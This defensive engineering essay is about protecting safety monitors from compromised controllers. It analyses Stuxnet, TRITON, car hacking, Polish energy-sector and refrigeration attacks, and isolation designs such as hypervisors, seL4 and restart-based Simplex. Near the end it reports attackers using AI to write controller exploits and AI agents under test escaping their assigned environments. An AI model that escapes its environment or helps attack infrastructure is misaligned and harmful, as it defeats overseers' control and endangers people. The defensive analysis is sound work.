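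For example, three substations might be joined in a triangle by identical lines. In this model, the power flowing directly from the first to the third must equal the flow from the first to the second plus the flow from the second to the third. The true readings might be 50, 30 and 20 megawatts, in that order. If the first meter reports 80 instead of 50, the sum no longer works and the software raises an alarm. If the third meter also reports 50 instead of 20, the sum works again (30 + 50 = 80), and the false readings pass the check because they describe a possible state of the grid.

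The triangle has three meters and two unknowns, so there is one spare reading to check against. Liu and colleagues prove that in a grid with m meters and n unknowns, an attacker who can alter any set of more than m − n meters can always get some false state past the check. An attacker who can choose which meters to alter may need far fewer. In simulations of a standard test grid with 300 connection points and 1,122 meters, altering 10 meters was enough in most cases to put a chosen error into one part of the estimate. So few are enough because each part of a grid directly affects only the meters near it.

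Liu and colleagues acknowledge several limits to this result. The attacker must know the grid's current configuration, which changes often and is normally available only in control centres. The attacker must also alter enough meters, or their readings on the way to the estimation software, and many meters are in protected substations. The equations are a linear approximation that becomes less accurate for large grids. An experienced operator may also notice something odd that the software doesn't detect.

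Machine learning could weaken the first of these conditions. Training a learned controller requires detailed operating data, which companies often gather in one place. CISA warns that anyone who obtains this data can use it to plan a more targeted attack. The agency also advises owners to protect network diagrams, logic diagrams and safety information, because these stay useful to an attacker for years.

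A control centre can defend the grid by protecting a set of meters that is enough to determine the whole state without the others. Any false state would change what at least one of those meters should read, and the attacker can't alter that meter to match. In the triangle, protecting any two meters is enough, because the attacker can then alter only the third, and changing one reading alone breaks the sum. The control centre therefore doesn't have to protect every meter equally, but it has to choose the protected ones carefully.

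### Adding compromise to the calculation

The usual safety calculation doesn't account for compromise. Suppose the vessel's controller lets the pressure rise out of control 0.1 times a year, and the monitor fails on 1 demand in 1,000. The vessel then bursts 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years.

Now add an illustrative 0.01 chance each year of a compromise that disables the monitor and drives the pressure up. The total becomes 0.0001 + 0.01 = 0.0101 a year, so the vessel bursts about once a century. A monitor 100 times more reliable would lower the first term to 0.000001 and the total to 0.010001, which is still about once a century.

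Separating the monitor from the controller reduces the larger term, the contribution from compromise. If an attacker who has compromised the controller has only a 1-in-10 chance of also reaching the monitor, that term falls from 0.01 to about 0.001, and the total falls to about 0.0011. In the other nine cases, the monitor stops nearly all of the attacker's dangerous commands, just as it would any other dangerous fault.

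| Compromise of the controller (0.01 a year) | Ruptures a year, monitor fails 1 in 1,000 | Ruptures a year, monitor fails 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| Always reaches the monitor | 0.0101 | 0.0100 |
| Reaches the monitor 1 time in 10 | 0.0011 | 0.0010 |
| Reaches the monitor 1 time in 100 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |

Like the beta factor for redundant channels, the chance that a compromise reaches both the controller and the monitor dominates the result. A more reliable monitor is worth buying only in the last row, where it halves the number of ruptures. If the monitor shares all of the controller's infrastructure, ordinary faults matter more than compromises only when the yearly chance of a compromise is below 0.0001.

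### Why attacks have no steady rate

Engineers can estimate the 0.1 in this calculation from maintenance records, but the 0.01 depends on whether somebody decides to attack. The chance of an attack may be close to zero for ten years and then rise sharply in a week because someone publishes a weakness in a widely used controller or two countries quarrel. Even if the rate were steady, ten years without an attack would show only that it is below 0.3 a year, by the rule Ladkin gives.

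*How PRA Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011), a paper on probabilistic risk assessment, argues that the probability of an attack may depend on information that the attacker has and the analyst doesn't. An owner who doesn't know that a supplier's password has leaked will underestimate the probability of an attack.

Attackers also choose their targets. Suppose there are two similar plants, one with a shared monitor that an attacker always reaches and one with a separated monitor that an attacker reaches 1 time in 10. The chance that somebody attacks one of them is 0.01 each year. If the attacker picks a plant at random, the yearly chance of a rupture is 0.01 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.0055. If the attacker knows which plant has the shared monitor and picks that one, the chance is 0.01. Multiplying the average threat by the average weakness gives 0.0055 in both cases, which understates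 the risk from the informed attacker by almost half.

An expert committee rejected this kind of multiplication for terrorism in the National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010). The committee accepted that risk depends on threat, vulnerability and consequence, but concluded that simply multiplying the three is not an adequate way to calculate it, because they are not independent. It explained that an analyst has to estimate their joint probability instead, which is much harder.

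Attacks can also arrive together. Popov (2017), in *Models of Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software Under Cyber-Attacks*, modelled a pair of software channels, either of which can trip the machine, and treated a successful attack as adding inputs on which a channel fails. When attackers synchronised attacks on the two channels, the pair could be more than ten times less reliable than when the attacks were independent. At a company with 200 vessels, ordinary faults will burst one vessel at a time, years apart, but if all the monitors get their updates from one server, a single compromise could disable them all in the same hour.

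The table of ruptures is therefore useful for comparing designs, but it predicts accidents poorly because nobody can defend the figure of 0.01. An engineer can still conclude that improving a shared monitor does little, since this holds for any value well above 0.0001.

### What a shared monitor still does well

Most faults don't involve an attacker, and a shared monitor can catch many of them. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017) describes a version of Simplex that runs on a single processor. In every control cycle, the backup controller first calculates a safe command and places it in the actuator's buffer. The primary controller then calculates its own command, which the monitor allows to replace the safe one only if the machine would remain safe. If the primary controller crashes partway through, the safe command is already in place.

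A hardware watchdog timer restarts the whole computer if a safety task hasn't finished on schedule. The computer then reloads all its software from memory that nothing can alter while the machine is running. Some small computers restart so quickly that the safety task can run again before its deadline, and the machine carries on undisturbed. Designers can therefore use an ordinary operating system without having to prove it correct.

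Abdi and colleagues assume that a fault may stop the backup controller or the monitor from producing output, but never changes their logic or output. They also assume that faults don't alter sensor readings and that they leave some minimum time between restarts. These assumptions are reasonable for a program that hangs, but an attacker can break all of them. Even if a restart removes malicious software, the clean copy has the same weakness, and restarting doesn't correct false sensor readings.

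Sharing also saves money, weight and power, which matters in a small drone, and it lets the monitor observe more. A monitor on the same computer can read the primary controller's memory and detect that the learned detector's confidence has dropped, or that a calculation is taking longer every minute. A monitor on separate equipment may receive only the final command. Garfinkel and Rosenblum describe the same trade-off in detecting break-ins. A program on the computer can observe much of what happens there but is easy to attack. Watching only the network traffic makes the monitor harder to attack, but also makes intrusions easier to hide.

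The earlier calculation gives a rough idea of when sharing is acceptable. If a machine has no network connection and an attacker would have to open a locked cabinet to reach it, the yearly chance of a compromise might be 1 in 100,000. With a fully shared monitor, the total would rise only from 0.0001 to 0.00011, and the cost of separation would be hard to justify. But somebody may connect the machine to a network five years later without thinking of the monitor.

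### Self-reported health

Many machines regularly report on their own condition. A controller might report every second that its tests have passed and that it is running the approved version of its software. These reports help detect ordinary faults, because nothing in a computer with a failing memory chip is designed to hide the failure. Once an attacker has compromised the controller, however, the attacker's software can send the same reports. The Stuxnet worm, for example, altered industrial controllers while operators saw normal readings.

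If an attacker who compromises the controller can also fake its health reports, a good report is very weak evidence that the controller is sound. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the controller is compromised. A sound controller reports good health 99.9% of the time, and a compromised one always does. After a good report, the chance of a compromise is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.999), which is still about 1%. Even if half of all attackers failed to fake the report, a good report would lower the chance only to about 0.5%.

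A separate check that an attacker can fake only 1 time in 10 would lower it to 0.1%. The check can be as simple as a mechanical gauge on the vessel that a technician compares with the controller's figure. CISA recommends training operators to check AI systems' output against other evidence, including temperature and vibration sensors, voltage readings and their own senses.

Reports can also harm the computer that receives them. Garfinkel and Rosenblum advise treating all information from a monitored computer as "tainted", because it may be misleading or exploit a bug in the program that reads it. A monitor that accepts long, complicated status messages from the primary controller gives an attacker another way in. A monitor that reads only a pressure from its own sensor is much less exposed to attack through the controller, but it provides less information about what the controller is doing.

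## Recorded attacks on controllers and protection systems

Attackers have exploited several of these shared dependencies in working plants, and researchers have used others to take over a car. In some cases, engineers had tried to separate the controller from its protection system, but the two still shared a network, a password or an engineer's computer.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malicious software aimed at the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. The plant ran thousands of centrifuges in groups of 164, called cascades. The centrifuges' rotors normally spun at about 63,000 revolutions a minute. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, explains that the rotors broke so often that the plant needed a protection system to keep running. When a centrifuge vibrated, valves cut it off from the rest of its cascade. If the gas pressure then rose too far, another valve let gas out. Separate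 controllers, a smaller model from the same manufacturer as those in the protection system, set the rotors' speed.

The plant therefore had different controllers for production and protection, and Stuxnet contained a different attack for each.

A version of the earlier attack, submitted to a public virus-scanning site in 2007, took over the protection controllers. All the protection system's pressure readings and valve commands passed through them, so the attackers gained control of the system's sensing, decisions and actions together. The malware recorded 21 seconds of normal readings and replayed them in a loop. The plant's own protection program kept running, but it received the recording, and its commands no longer had any effect. The control room's screens and software alarms got their figures from the same controllers, so they also received the recording while the real pressure rose.

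The later attack, from 2009, suspended the normal control program and changed the speed of the rotors. Many accounts say that it also replayed recorded readings, but Langner calls this the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet. Any screen that showed rotor speed would have read it from the controller's memory, which still held the last value from before the attack. A frozen speed reading might have been less noticeable than a frozen pressure reading, because rotor speed is normally constant while pressure fluctuates. Langner could not establish whether the plant displayed rotor speed at all.

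Hearing was the staff's one independent way to detect the attack. When a hall of centrifuges slows almost to a stop and speeds up again, the sound changes noticeably, and Langner thinks experienced workers could have heard it if they had taken off their ear protection.

The protection system kept working during the later attack. When rotors broke, it would have isolated them and released the excess pressure. But the use of separate controllers does little to explain why it kept working. Langner points out that the attackers could have disabled it too with a small piece of code they had already written for the earlier version. He concludes that they wanted rotors to keep failing without an obvious cause, and that wrecking a whole cascade at once would have exposed the attack.

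The plant's control systems had no internet connection either. According to Langner, the first version of the malware travelled on an engineer's computer or in an infected configuration file on a USB stick, and the second could also spread by itself through trusted networks. Engineers have to connect a computer to a controller to program it, so isolating the control systems from the internet did not keep the malware out.

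Nobody outside the operation knows how much damage Stuxnet did. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) found that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, out of a peak of 8,692, in late 2009 or early 2010. Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency put ordinary failures at up to 10% a year, or about 70 a month. Losing 1,000 within a few months far exceeds that rate, and Iran's president admitted that hostile software had caused problems for "a limited number" of centrifuges. But a badly made batch could also have failed together. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that the plant used the motor equipment that Stuxnet searched for, and they thought independent safety systems might have saved some centrifuges by emptying them of gas. Stuxnet is the most likely explanation, but the figure of 1,000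 is an estimate of all the centrifuges Iran replaced, whatever the reason.

### TRITON

In 2017, attackers reached the protection system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) calls the malware, TRITON, the first to target a safety instrumented system. Stuxnet had earlier attacked the protection controllers at Natanz, but that system existed mainly to keep fragile centrifuges running, whereas the Saudi plant's system was there to prevent accidents that could kill people.

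The controllers were Triconex units, which are built to a higher standard than ordinary industrial controllers. Each has three processors that vote on the result, but all three run the same program, so voting gives no protection once an attacker has replaced that program.

The plant had two further barriers, and neither worked as intended. The first was network separation. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the attackers moved from the office network through the plant's operating network to the safety system. Jeffries and colleagues say the owner had not properly separated the safety network, and that the attackers had been in the office network for at least a year before they reached the safety controllers.

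*TRISIS Malware* (2017), by the industrial security company Dragos, uses another name for the same malware and explains why plants connect the two systems. Sharing a network reduces the wiring and support needed, and it lets operators see the protection system's readings on their usual screens. But anyone who takes over an engineer's remote connection to the plant may then be able to reach the service that programs the protection system.

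The second barrier was a physical key switch on the controller. The controller accepts changes to its program when the switch is in the "program" position, but not in the "run" position. Dragos reports that the plant had left the switch in the program position during normal operation. An attacker can't turn the key over a network, so leaving it in the run position would have made the attack much harder, even with the network open.

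The plant shut down because of bugs in the attackers' malware. The FBI says the bugs caused an anomaly, which several of the safety controllers detected, and that the plant then automatically entered a safe state. Jeffries and colleagues describe the anomaly as a failed check on the controllers' code. Safety controllers stop the process when they detect a fault in themselves, for the same reason that a spring closes the shutoff valve on the chemical vessel when the air supply fails. The designers intended the check for random faults, but it also worked against faulty malware.

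That is weak evidence that the design would stop a better-prepared attacker, because the check detected an error in the malware. A version without the error might have stayed in the controllers unnoticed. Jeffries and colleagues add that researchers have since confirmed TRITON's capabilities in test environments.

The attackers' aim remains uncertain. In December 2017, Dragos considered whether the attackers wanted to stop production or cause physical damage, and thought the first more likely because it is easier. Stopping production is fairly easy because any noticeable fault in a protection system makes operators doubt it and halt the plant while they investigate, whereas causing damage takes detailed knowledge of the process and of any mechanical protection. Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* suggested that the attackers might have caused the shutdown by accident while exploring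 the system for later use. The FBI's later account fits this explanation best, since attackers who wanted only to stop the plant would have had little need for the complete remote control that TRITON gave them.

Disabling a protection system does not cause an accident by itself. An alert from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) quotes US analysts who noted that such a system doesn't directly control the process, so a process that is working correctly will continue. They warned that the malware could be very damaging if combined with an attack on the process. The controller of the chemical vessel lets the pressure run away about once in ten years, so with its protection secretly disabled the vessel would last about ten years on average. An attacker who could also command the feed valve would not have to wait for such a failure. In Saudi Arabia, the route to the safety controllers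 ran through the operating network, so the attackers were already close to the equipment they would have needed to attack the process as well.

The attackers also had time, because a failing protection system looks like a maintenance problem. The FBI says they used the malware in June 2017 and again in August. Jeffries and colleagues report that the plant's support team could not at first identify the failures as an attack, and that the owner called in security specialists only after the failures recurred. The FBI says the attackers later regained access to a file server to learn how the plant had responded.

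The US government attributes TRITON to a Russian state research institute, and in 2022 it unsealed charges against one of the institute's employees. In an early report, Dragos, which had not received all of the malware's files, wrote that TRITON exploited no inherent weakness in the manufacturer's products. Later investigators found that it used a previously unknown flaw in the controllers' built-in software. The manufacturer fixed the flaw in 2018, but older versions of the software were still in use when the FBI wrote its notice.

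### Brakes and CD players

Cars connect their computers, of which a luxury model had up to 70 by 2011, through common internal networks, so even the entertainment system may be able to command the brakes. In 2010, researchers at the University of Washington and the University of California, San Diego, showed that after connecting their own equipment to one car's internal network, they could apply or release individual brakes whatever the driver did.

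Critics replied that anyone who can get inside a car to attach equipment could just as easily cut the brake lines. Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues addressed this objection in *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* (2011). They found several ways into a mass-produced saloon that did not require touching it, including the media player, the hands-free phone connection and the cellular unit that calls for help after a crash. Each gave them enough access to control the car's other systems. A computer that mechanics use to diagnose faults could also pass an attack on to the cars connected to it.

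Manufacturers connected the media player to the car's other systems so that it could play warning chimes and show messages from those systems, and so that mechanics could update all the car's software through a single route. None of this requires the media player to be able to release a brake, but every component on a shared network like this has at least indirect access to every other.

A safety monitor on such a network therefore shares its path to the actuators with other devices. Even if the monitor brakes in time to avoid a wall, a compromised media player could release the brakes.

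These attacks were experiments, and nobody was hurt. Checkoway and colleagues tested one car and did not establish how widely other models shared its weaknesses, though manufacturers often reuse parts across models. They also noted that steering and the parking brake were among the last functions that computers did not control in most cars of the time. A self-driving car also needs computer-controlled steering, which removes one of the driver's remaining ways to respond to an attack.

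The problem got wide attention in the summer of 2015 through what *Exploring Controller Area Networks* (Foster and Koscher, 2015) calls the "highly publicized attack" by Miller and Valasek. Foster had studied add-on devices that owners plug into a car to give it a data connection, and found that security was often an afterthought. Such a device can open a new route to the brakes years after the manufacturer finished its safety analysis.

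### The Polish power plants

On 29 December 2025, in cold and snowy weather, attackers targeted at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, two plants that supply heat and electricity, and a manufacturing company, trying to destroy equipment and data. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, one of the country's national computer security teams, compares the attacks to arson.

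Many of the farms had divided their networks into sections to contain intruders, but at each farm a single device was both the firewall between the sections and the gateway for remote access from the internet. The attackers had administrator rights on that device, which let them open every section. CERT Polska adds that companies in the industry often use the same accounts and passwords at several sites. One stolen password may therefore have opened many farms, which would make it a common cause of failure for sites many kilometres apart.

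The attackers then disabled the units through which the grid operator monitors and controls each farm. According to CISA's summary, quoted by CyberScoop, the farms kept producing but the operator could not control or monitor them as intended. Generation did not depend on the units, which handled communication and remote control. CERT Polska believes the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation too, though even losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

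In two cases, they also disabled protection relays, which detect electrical faults and isolate the faulty equipment. Losing a relay, like losing a chemical plant's protection system, has no visible effect until a fault occurs. The relays were meant to work whatever happened to the farm's other controllers, but they were on the same network and still had a factory-set password. CERT Polska says following the manufacturer's instructions would have disabled the account the attackers used.

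At the larger of the two heat and power plants, which supplies nearly half a million customers, security software recognised and blocked the data-wiping program. The attack on the smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people, took more than three months to analyse. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces it to one of the wind farms.

The farm and the plant were not directly connected, but both had equipment on a private mobile network that the grid operator used to communicate with power sites. The operator had foreseen that an intruder at a farm might try to use this link, so it required its communications with the farm's control unit to pass through a simple serial connection. The farm complied, but the requirement didn't cover the mobile router's administration page, and the router was also connected to the farm's ordinary network.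 Once the attackers were on the private network, a configuration error let them contact any other device there. One of these, a controller at the heat and power plant, still had its default password and gave them a way into the plant's own network.

The attackers spent a week exploring and then switched several controllers into a stopped mode, which shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system. Operators recovered quickly by resetting the controllers and reloading their programs from backups, and no customer lost heat or electricity. But the reset also erased the controllers' logs.

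CERT Polska knows of no earlier real attack that used a private mobile network in this way, and it found that the same configuration error is common in Poland. An engineer's diagram of the heat and power plant would probably not have included a wind farm's router. Rescana's *CERT Polska Report* says that CERT Polska blames a group linked to Russia's FSB, while the security companies Dragos and ESET suggest that a group linked to Russian military intelligence may have been involved.

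### Refrigeration controllers

In October and November 2026, attackers changed the settings of refrigeration systems in several European countries. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA, FBI Urge Action to Protect Industrial Refrigeration Networks* (2026) reports that supermarkets had to destroy food after attackers set some systems to as much as 50 °C, and that cold rooms at France's national blood service went to 110 °C. The 110 °C figure seems more likely to be the setting than the temperature the rooms reached.

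Here the attackers could reach many of the controllers directly over the internet, without first crossing from an office network into a plant, because owners had put them online so that technicians could adjust them remotely. Many shops used the same supplier's product, so the same method worked repeatedly. The number of exposed controllers of the affected types fell by 53% after the attacks, according to a count by Censys, a company that scans the internet, cited in Infosecurity Magazine.

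The same remote connection often carries the temperature readings. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Cyber Threats to Refrigeration Systems*, US agencies warned that attackers could also prevent operators from seeing the current temperature, and Ireland's cyber security centre told owners to check their alarm settings for unauthorised changes. If one controller both cools the room and raises the high-temperature alarm, an attacker who takes it over can spoil the stock without triggering a warning, unless the room also has a battery-powered thermometer with its own alarm.

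### AI systems as attackers

Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) describes an August advisory in which CISA, the FBI and other agencies warned that attackers were using AI to generate scripts for breaking into Siemens S7 controllers. Stuxnet targeted the same product family, and so did the attackers who stopped the controllers at the smaller Polish plant.

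In November, CISA issued a broader alert about tools that use language models to automate stages of an attack. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that the agency had responded to many incidents involving them, including some at operators of critical infrastructure, though it gave no number. CISA said the tools use known techniques against known weaknesses, but let attackers "operate at a greater speed and scale".

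The speed and scale of attacks affect some defences more than others. Fitting two different types of controller, for example, delays attackers less if they can find weaknesses quickly and with little effort. Attacks on a large scale also make it more likely that many sites will fail on the same day. At the Polish farms, the destruction already seems to have been partly automated. A key switch in the right position is less affected, since it blocks program changes however fast the attacker works.

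The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures how well AI systems can attack simulated networks. These tests don't depend on a victim noticing an attack and reporting it. But a simulated network contains only the equipment and defences its builders included, and the scores can't be used to predict how often somebody will attack a real plant.

In incidents in 2026, AI agents under test also left their assigned environments. The incidents involved software agents rather than machinery, but they show that a learned system can itself start a compromise. A monitor may therefore need protection from the primary controller even when no outsider has broken in.

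### How often this happens

Nobody can estimate from these cases how often attackers reach a protection system. Jeffries and colleagues call TRITON one of the "few publicly reported incidents" of malware designed to cause physical damage, and the incidents that are reported publicly are not a representative sample.

Several of the attacks were discovered largely by luck. Investigators found TRITON because it had bugs. The early version of Stuxnet sat in a public malware collection for years before anybody understood it, and Langner thinks it might never have been discovered if the attackers had not left its code in the more conspicuous later version. The smaller Polish plant first blamed a contractor doing maintenance at the time, and reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska investigated it as a possible attack because it knew what had happened elsewhere that day. On a day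 without other incidents, a similar failure might well have been recorded as human error.

Owners may also suspect an attack when equipment has simply broken. MeriTalk cites a Reuters report that the US Defense Department was treating freezer failures at military shops in August 2026 as suspected hacking. At least six shops were affected, but Reuters could not establish whether investigators had found the cause.

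Successful defences are even harder to count. Suppose attackers break into 100 plants, and separation keeps them from reaching the protection system in 90. If only the other 10 cases become public, an engineer who took them as typical would wrongly conclude that separation never works.

The count also depends on what is treated as one attack. The Polish operation could count as one, because CERT Polska attributes all of it to one group acting on a single day, or as more than 30, because each farm had its own equipment. The larger number may be the relevant one for an insurer of a single wind farm, but a national grid operator would be seriously mistaken to treat the 30 as independent, because the loss of many farms at once would then seem almost impossible.

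## Separating the monitor from the controller

The intruders in Saudi Arabia and Poland reached protective equipment through networks, passwords and tools that it shared with other systems. Engineers can remove these shared dependencies one at a time.

| What the monitor gets | Compromise it can withstand | What usually stays shared |
|---|---|---|
| Its own process or container | One misbehaving program | Operating system, memory, chip |
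| Its own virtual machine | The controller's whole operating system | Hypervisor, chip, power supply |
| Its own processor | All software on the controller's computer | Sensors, network, engineers' tools |
| Its own network and passwords | An intruder on the plant network | Supplier, sensors, staff |
| Its own sensor | False readings from the controller's sensor | Often the valve or brakes |
| No computer at all | Any change to software | The physical equipment and its design assumptions |

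A monitor can have one of these protections without the others.

### Containers

A container gives a program a restricted view of the computer's files, network and devices, but the program still runs on the same operating system as everything else. In *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2018) put a small drone's primary controller in a container and ran the monitor and backup controller outside it. The container could use only one of the computer's four processor cores and had no direct access to the sensors or the internet.

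The researchers then acted as an attacker inside the container. When they shut down the primary controller in flight, the monitor detected that commands had stopped arriving and switched to the backup. But when they ran a program that only read or wrote a large block of memory, the drone drifted and soon crashed. The program stayed on its own core and needed no special permission, but all four cores share the same memory, and the program used it so heavily that the flight software outside the container could not keep up. Once the researchers limited how often the container's core could use the memory, the same attack only made the drone wobble briefly.

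Chen and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot break out of the container. That assumption depends on Linux, which has millions of lines of code. They recommend a formally verified operating system instead, but knew of no autopilot hardware that worked with one.

### Virtual machines on one chip

A hypervisor is a small program that divides a computer into virtual machines, each with its own operating system. An attacker who takes over one of these operating systems still has to get past the hypervisor to reach the others.

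Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, used a hypervisor to run two separate virtual machines on a single chip. One ran Linux and a neural network. The other, which was protected, held the monitor, the backup controller and the connections to the motors and safety sensors. The network received measurements from the protected machine and sent commands back to it, but had no direct access to the motors.

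The design was first used to balance a rod on the end of a motorised arm. The monitor used a Lyapunov function to detect when the rod was approaching the limit of what the backup could recover from, and then switched to the backup. It also switched if no new command arrived in time. When somebody pushed the rod hard, the neural network made it less stable. The monitor switched to the backup, which steadied the rod, and the network then took over again.

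Over 10,000 measurements, the trip from the protected machine to the network and back took between 0.3 and 3.98 milliseconds, so the slowest trips nearly filled the 4-millisecond control cycle. Since 10,000 cycles take only 40 seconds, a longer run could well include some late commands. The monitor would handle these safely, but each could cause a needless switch to the backup.

The second test used a wheeled rover in a corridor 20 metres long. The monitor measured distances with lidar and set lower speed limits as obstacles got closer. If one came too close, the monitor stopped the rover until a person allowed it to continue. The rover stopped in time when the researchers drove it towards a wall at nearly 3 metres per second. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor commanded a stop within a tenth of a second.

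Nesti and colleagues also simulated an attack by doubling the neural network's speed commands, which raised the maximum from 1 metre per second to 2. The rover weaved more but finished the course, because the monitor limited its speed near the walls. They acknowledge that this might not count as a proper cyber-attack. The simulation tested the monitor's response to bad commands but not the hypervisor, because it didn't include any attempt to get past the hypervisor.

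The test also exposed a weak assumption. The corridor was only about two metres wide, so the researchers used shorter safety distances at the sides to avoid constant stops. They justified this partly on the grounds that the neural network never commands more than 1 metre per second. An attacker who controls the network's side of the chip can remove that limit, as the simulated attack did. One successful run at 2 metres per second does not show that the side distances are safe.

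Both virtual machines still depend on the hypervisor, the chip and its power supply. The rover's neural network and monitor also used the same lidar, so a false reading could cause errors in both.

### The seL4 proof and the DARPA helicopter

When the separation between monitor and controller depends on a hypervisor or an operating system's kernel, a proof that this component is correct is especially valuable. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls which programs can use which memory and devices. In 2009, researchers in Australia proved that the behaviour of a small kernel called seL4, written in roughly 8,700 lines of C, matches its formal specification. Later proofs showed that the kernel enforces access permissions, so a program cannot alter memory it has no permission to change. For some processors, researchers also proved that the compiled machine code matches the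 C code.

These proofs assume that the hardware works correctly. They cover particular versions and configurations, and they don't rule out information leaks through timing. They also don't check whether the permissions are right, so if an engineer mistakenly lets the camera software write to the flight controller's memory, the kernel will allow it, as specified.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested seL4 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. One of the test vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. In 2015, professional attackers had six weeks to break into it, with more access than a real attacker would probably have, but failed to disrupt its operation. In February 2017, the helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board while malicious camera software and a virus from an infected USB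 stick attacked its mission computer. seL4's developers reported that the attack compromised some subsystems but didn't affect safe flight, and that the pilot never touched the controls.

This is better evidence than the rover test, because skilled people were trying to get past the separation. They had limited time, though, and their failure doesn't prove that nobody could succeed. The helicopter could also fly without its camera software, but a machine can't operate without a controller. If attackers compromise a learned primary controller, the machine therefore needs a monitor and a backup controller on the protected side, as well as isolation of the primary.

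### A separate chip

System-Level Simplex, a design from 2009, moves the monitor and the backup controller to a separate chip. In S3A, a version Mohan and colleagues built in 2012, this chip also holds the connections to the sensors and actuators. The primary controller runs on an ordinary computer, gets its readings from the chip and sends its commands back through it. An attacker who fully controls that computer, including its operating system, still can't move the machine unless the chip passes on the command.

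S3A also times the primary controller's program to check that it is running normally. In a test with a rod balanced on a moving cart, the controller ran 50 times a second. Each calculation took about 5 microseconds, and the normal times fell within a range about 0.6 microseconds wide. The controller signalled the chip at the start and end of each calculation, and the chip switched to the backup if the interval was too long or too short. The chip also timed the controller's idle periods so that an attacker couldn't use them to run other code.

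To simulate intrusions, the researchers added loops of arithmetic to the control program. Even a loop that ran only once took the calculation outside the normal band, and the chip could detect this within 6 microseconds. For comparison, a monitor that checked only the movement of the rod and cart took 100 milliseconds to detect the problem when the researchers sent the cart's motor the maximum voltage.

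The added loops are easy for a timing check to detect because they add running time. An attacker could change a single number in the program, such as how strongly the cart responds to a tilt, without adding any code or running time. The timing check could miss this change, and the chip would then have to detect the rod's dangerous movement.

Learned controllers would also be harder to check by timing. In Nesti and colleagues' pendulum, the round-trip time to the neural network varied by about 3.7 milliseconds, roughly 6,000 times the width of the band in S3A. An attacker could run a lot of extra code in that time.

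Mohan and colleagues assume that the chip is trustworthy, that only authorised engineers can access it, and that nobody updates it remotely. They accept that this may seem only to move the security problem from the computer to the chip, but argue that the chip has a smaller job, keeping the machine safe, so engineers can improve the primary controller without changing the chip's safety logic. A manufacturer can also use a chip with permanently fixed circuits.

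The monitoring chip only prevents hazards that its designers wrote rules for. Mohan and colleagues give the example of Stuxnet's changes to motor speed, which would reach the motors if the monitor had no rule about speed. The monitor also depends on the same sensors as the primary controller.

### Restarting before an attacker can do damage

A single computer can also get some protection by restarting regularly. The restart-based version of Simplex described earlier handles programs that hang, but Abdi and colleagues assumed that faults never change the output of the monitor or backup controller. *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2017) drops that assumption and supposes that an attacker can take over all the software between restarts.

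After each restart, the computer loads clean software as before but keeps its network and other outside connections off. The backup controller runs the machine while another program calculates how long an attacker would need to cause damage. That program sets a separate hardware timer for the next restart, and the timer then ignores further instructions. The computer turns on its connections and starts the primary controller only after the timer is set.

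The restart time has to meet three conditions:

- Whatever commands the attacker sends, the machine must stay safe until the restart is complete.
- The machine must also stay safe while the backup controller takes over.
- The backup controller must then bring the machine into the recoverable set within a fixed time.

Suppose the chemical vessel from earlier is at 8 bar and ruptures at 16. If an attacker can raise the pressure by at most 0.5 bar a second, a rupture takes at least 16 seconds. The restart takes 2 seconds, during which the feed valve stays as the attacker left it. The backup controller then needs 6 seconds to close the valve, so the restart must begin less than 8 seconds after the connections come on. At 12 bar, the vessel could rupture in 8 seconds, which is as long as restarting and closing the valve take, so the backup controller must stay in charge, with the connections off,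 until the pressure falls.

Repeated restarts suit slow machines better than fast ones. Abdi and colleagues calculated that a warehouse's temperature controller could run for up to 6,235 seconds, or about an hour and three-quarters, between restarts. For a small model helicopter on a laboratory stand, the longest safe interval was 1.23 seconds. The primary controller would be available 99.9% of the time in the warehouse but only 64.3% of the time in the helicopter. When the researchers switched off the helicopter's fans as soon as its connections came on after each restart, it never hit the surface below, but it made no progress along its course.

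As with the earlier version, restarting doesn't correct false sensor readings or fix the weakness that let the attacker in. If a machine restarts every 20 seconds and an attacker has a 1% chance of causing damage in each period, the chance of damage within 100 periods, or about half an hour, is 63%. An attack that needs a minute of uninterrupted access would never succeed. The researchers also vary the order in which programs start and run, to make the same attack harder to repeat.

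### Networks, keys and passwords

A one-way data link can protect a monitor from intruders on the plant's network. It usually consists of an optical fibre with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. The monitor can send its readings to the control room, but nobody can send anything back through the link. A firewall can also block incoming traffic, but anyone with its administrator password can change its rules, as the attackers did at the Polish wind farms.

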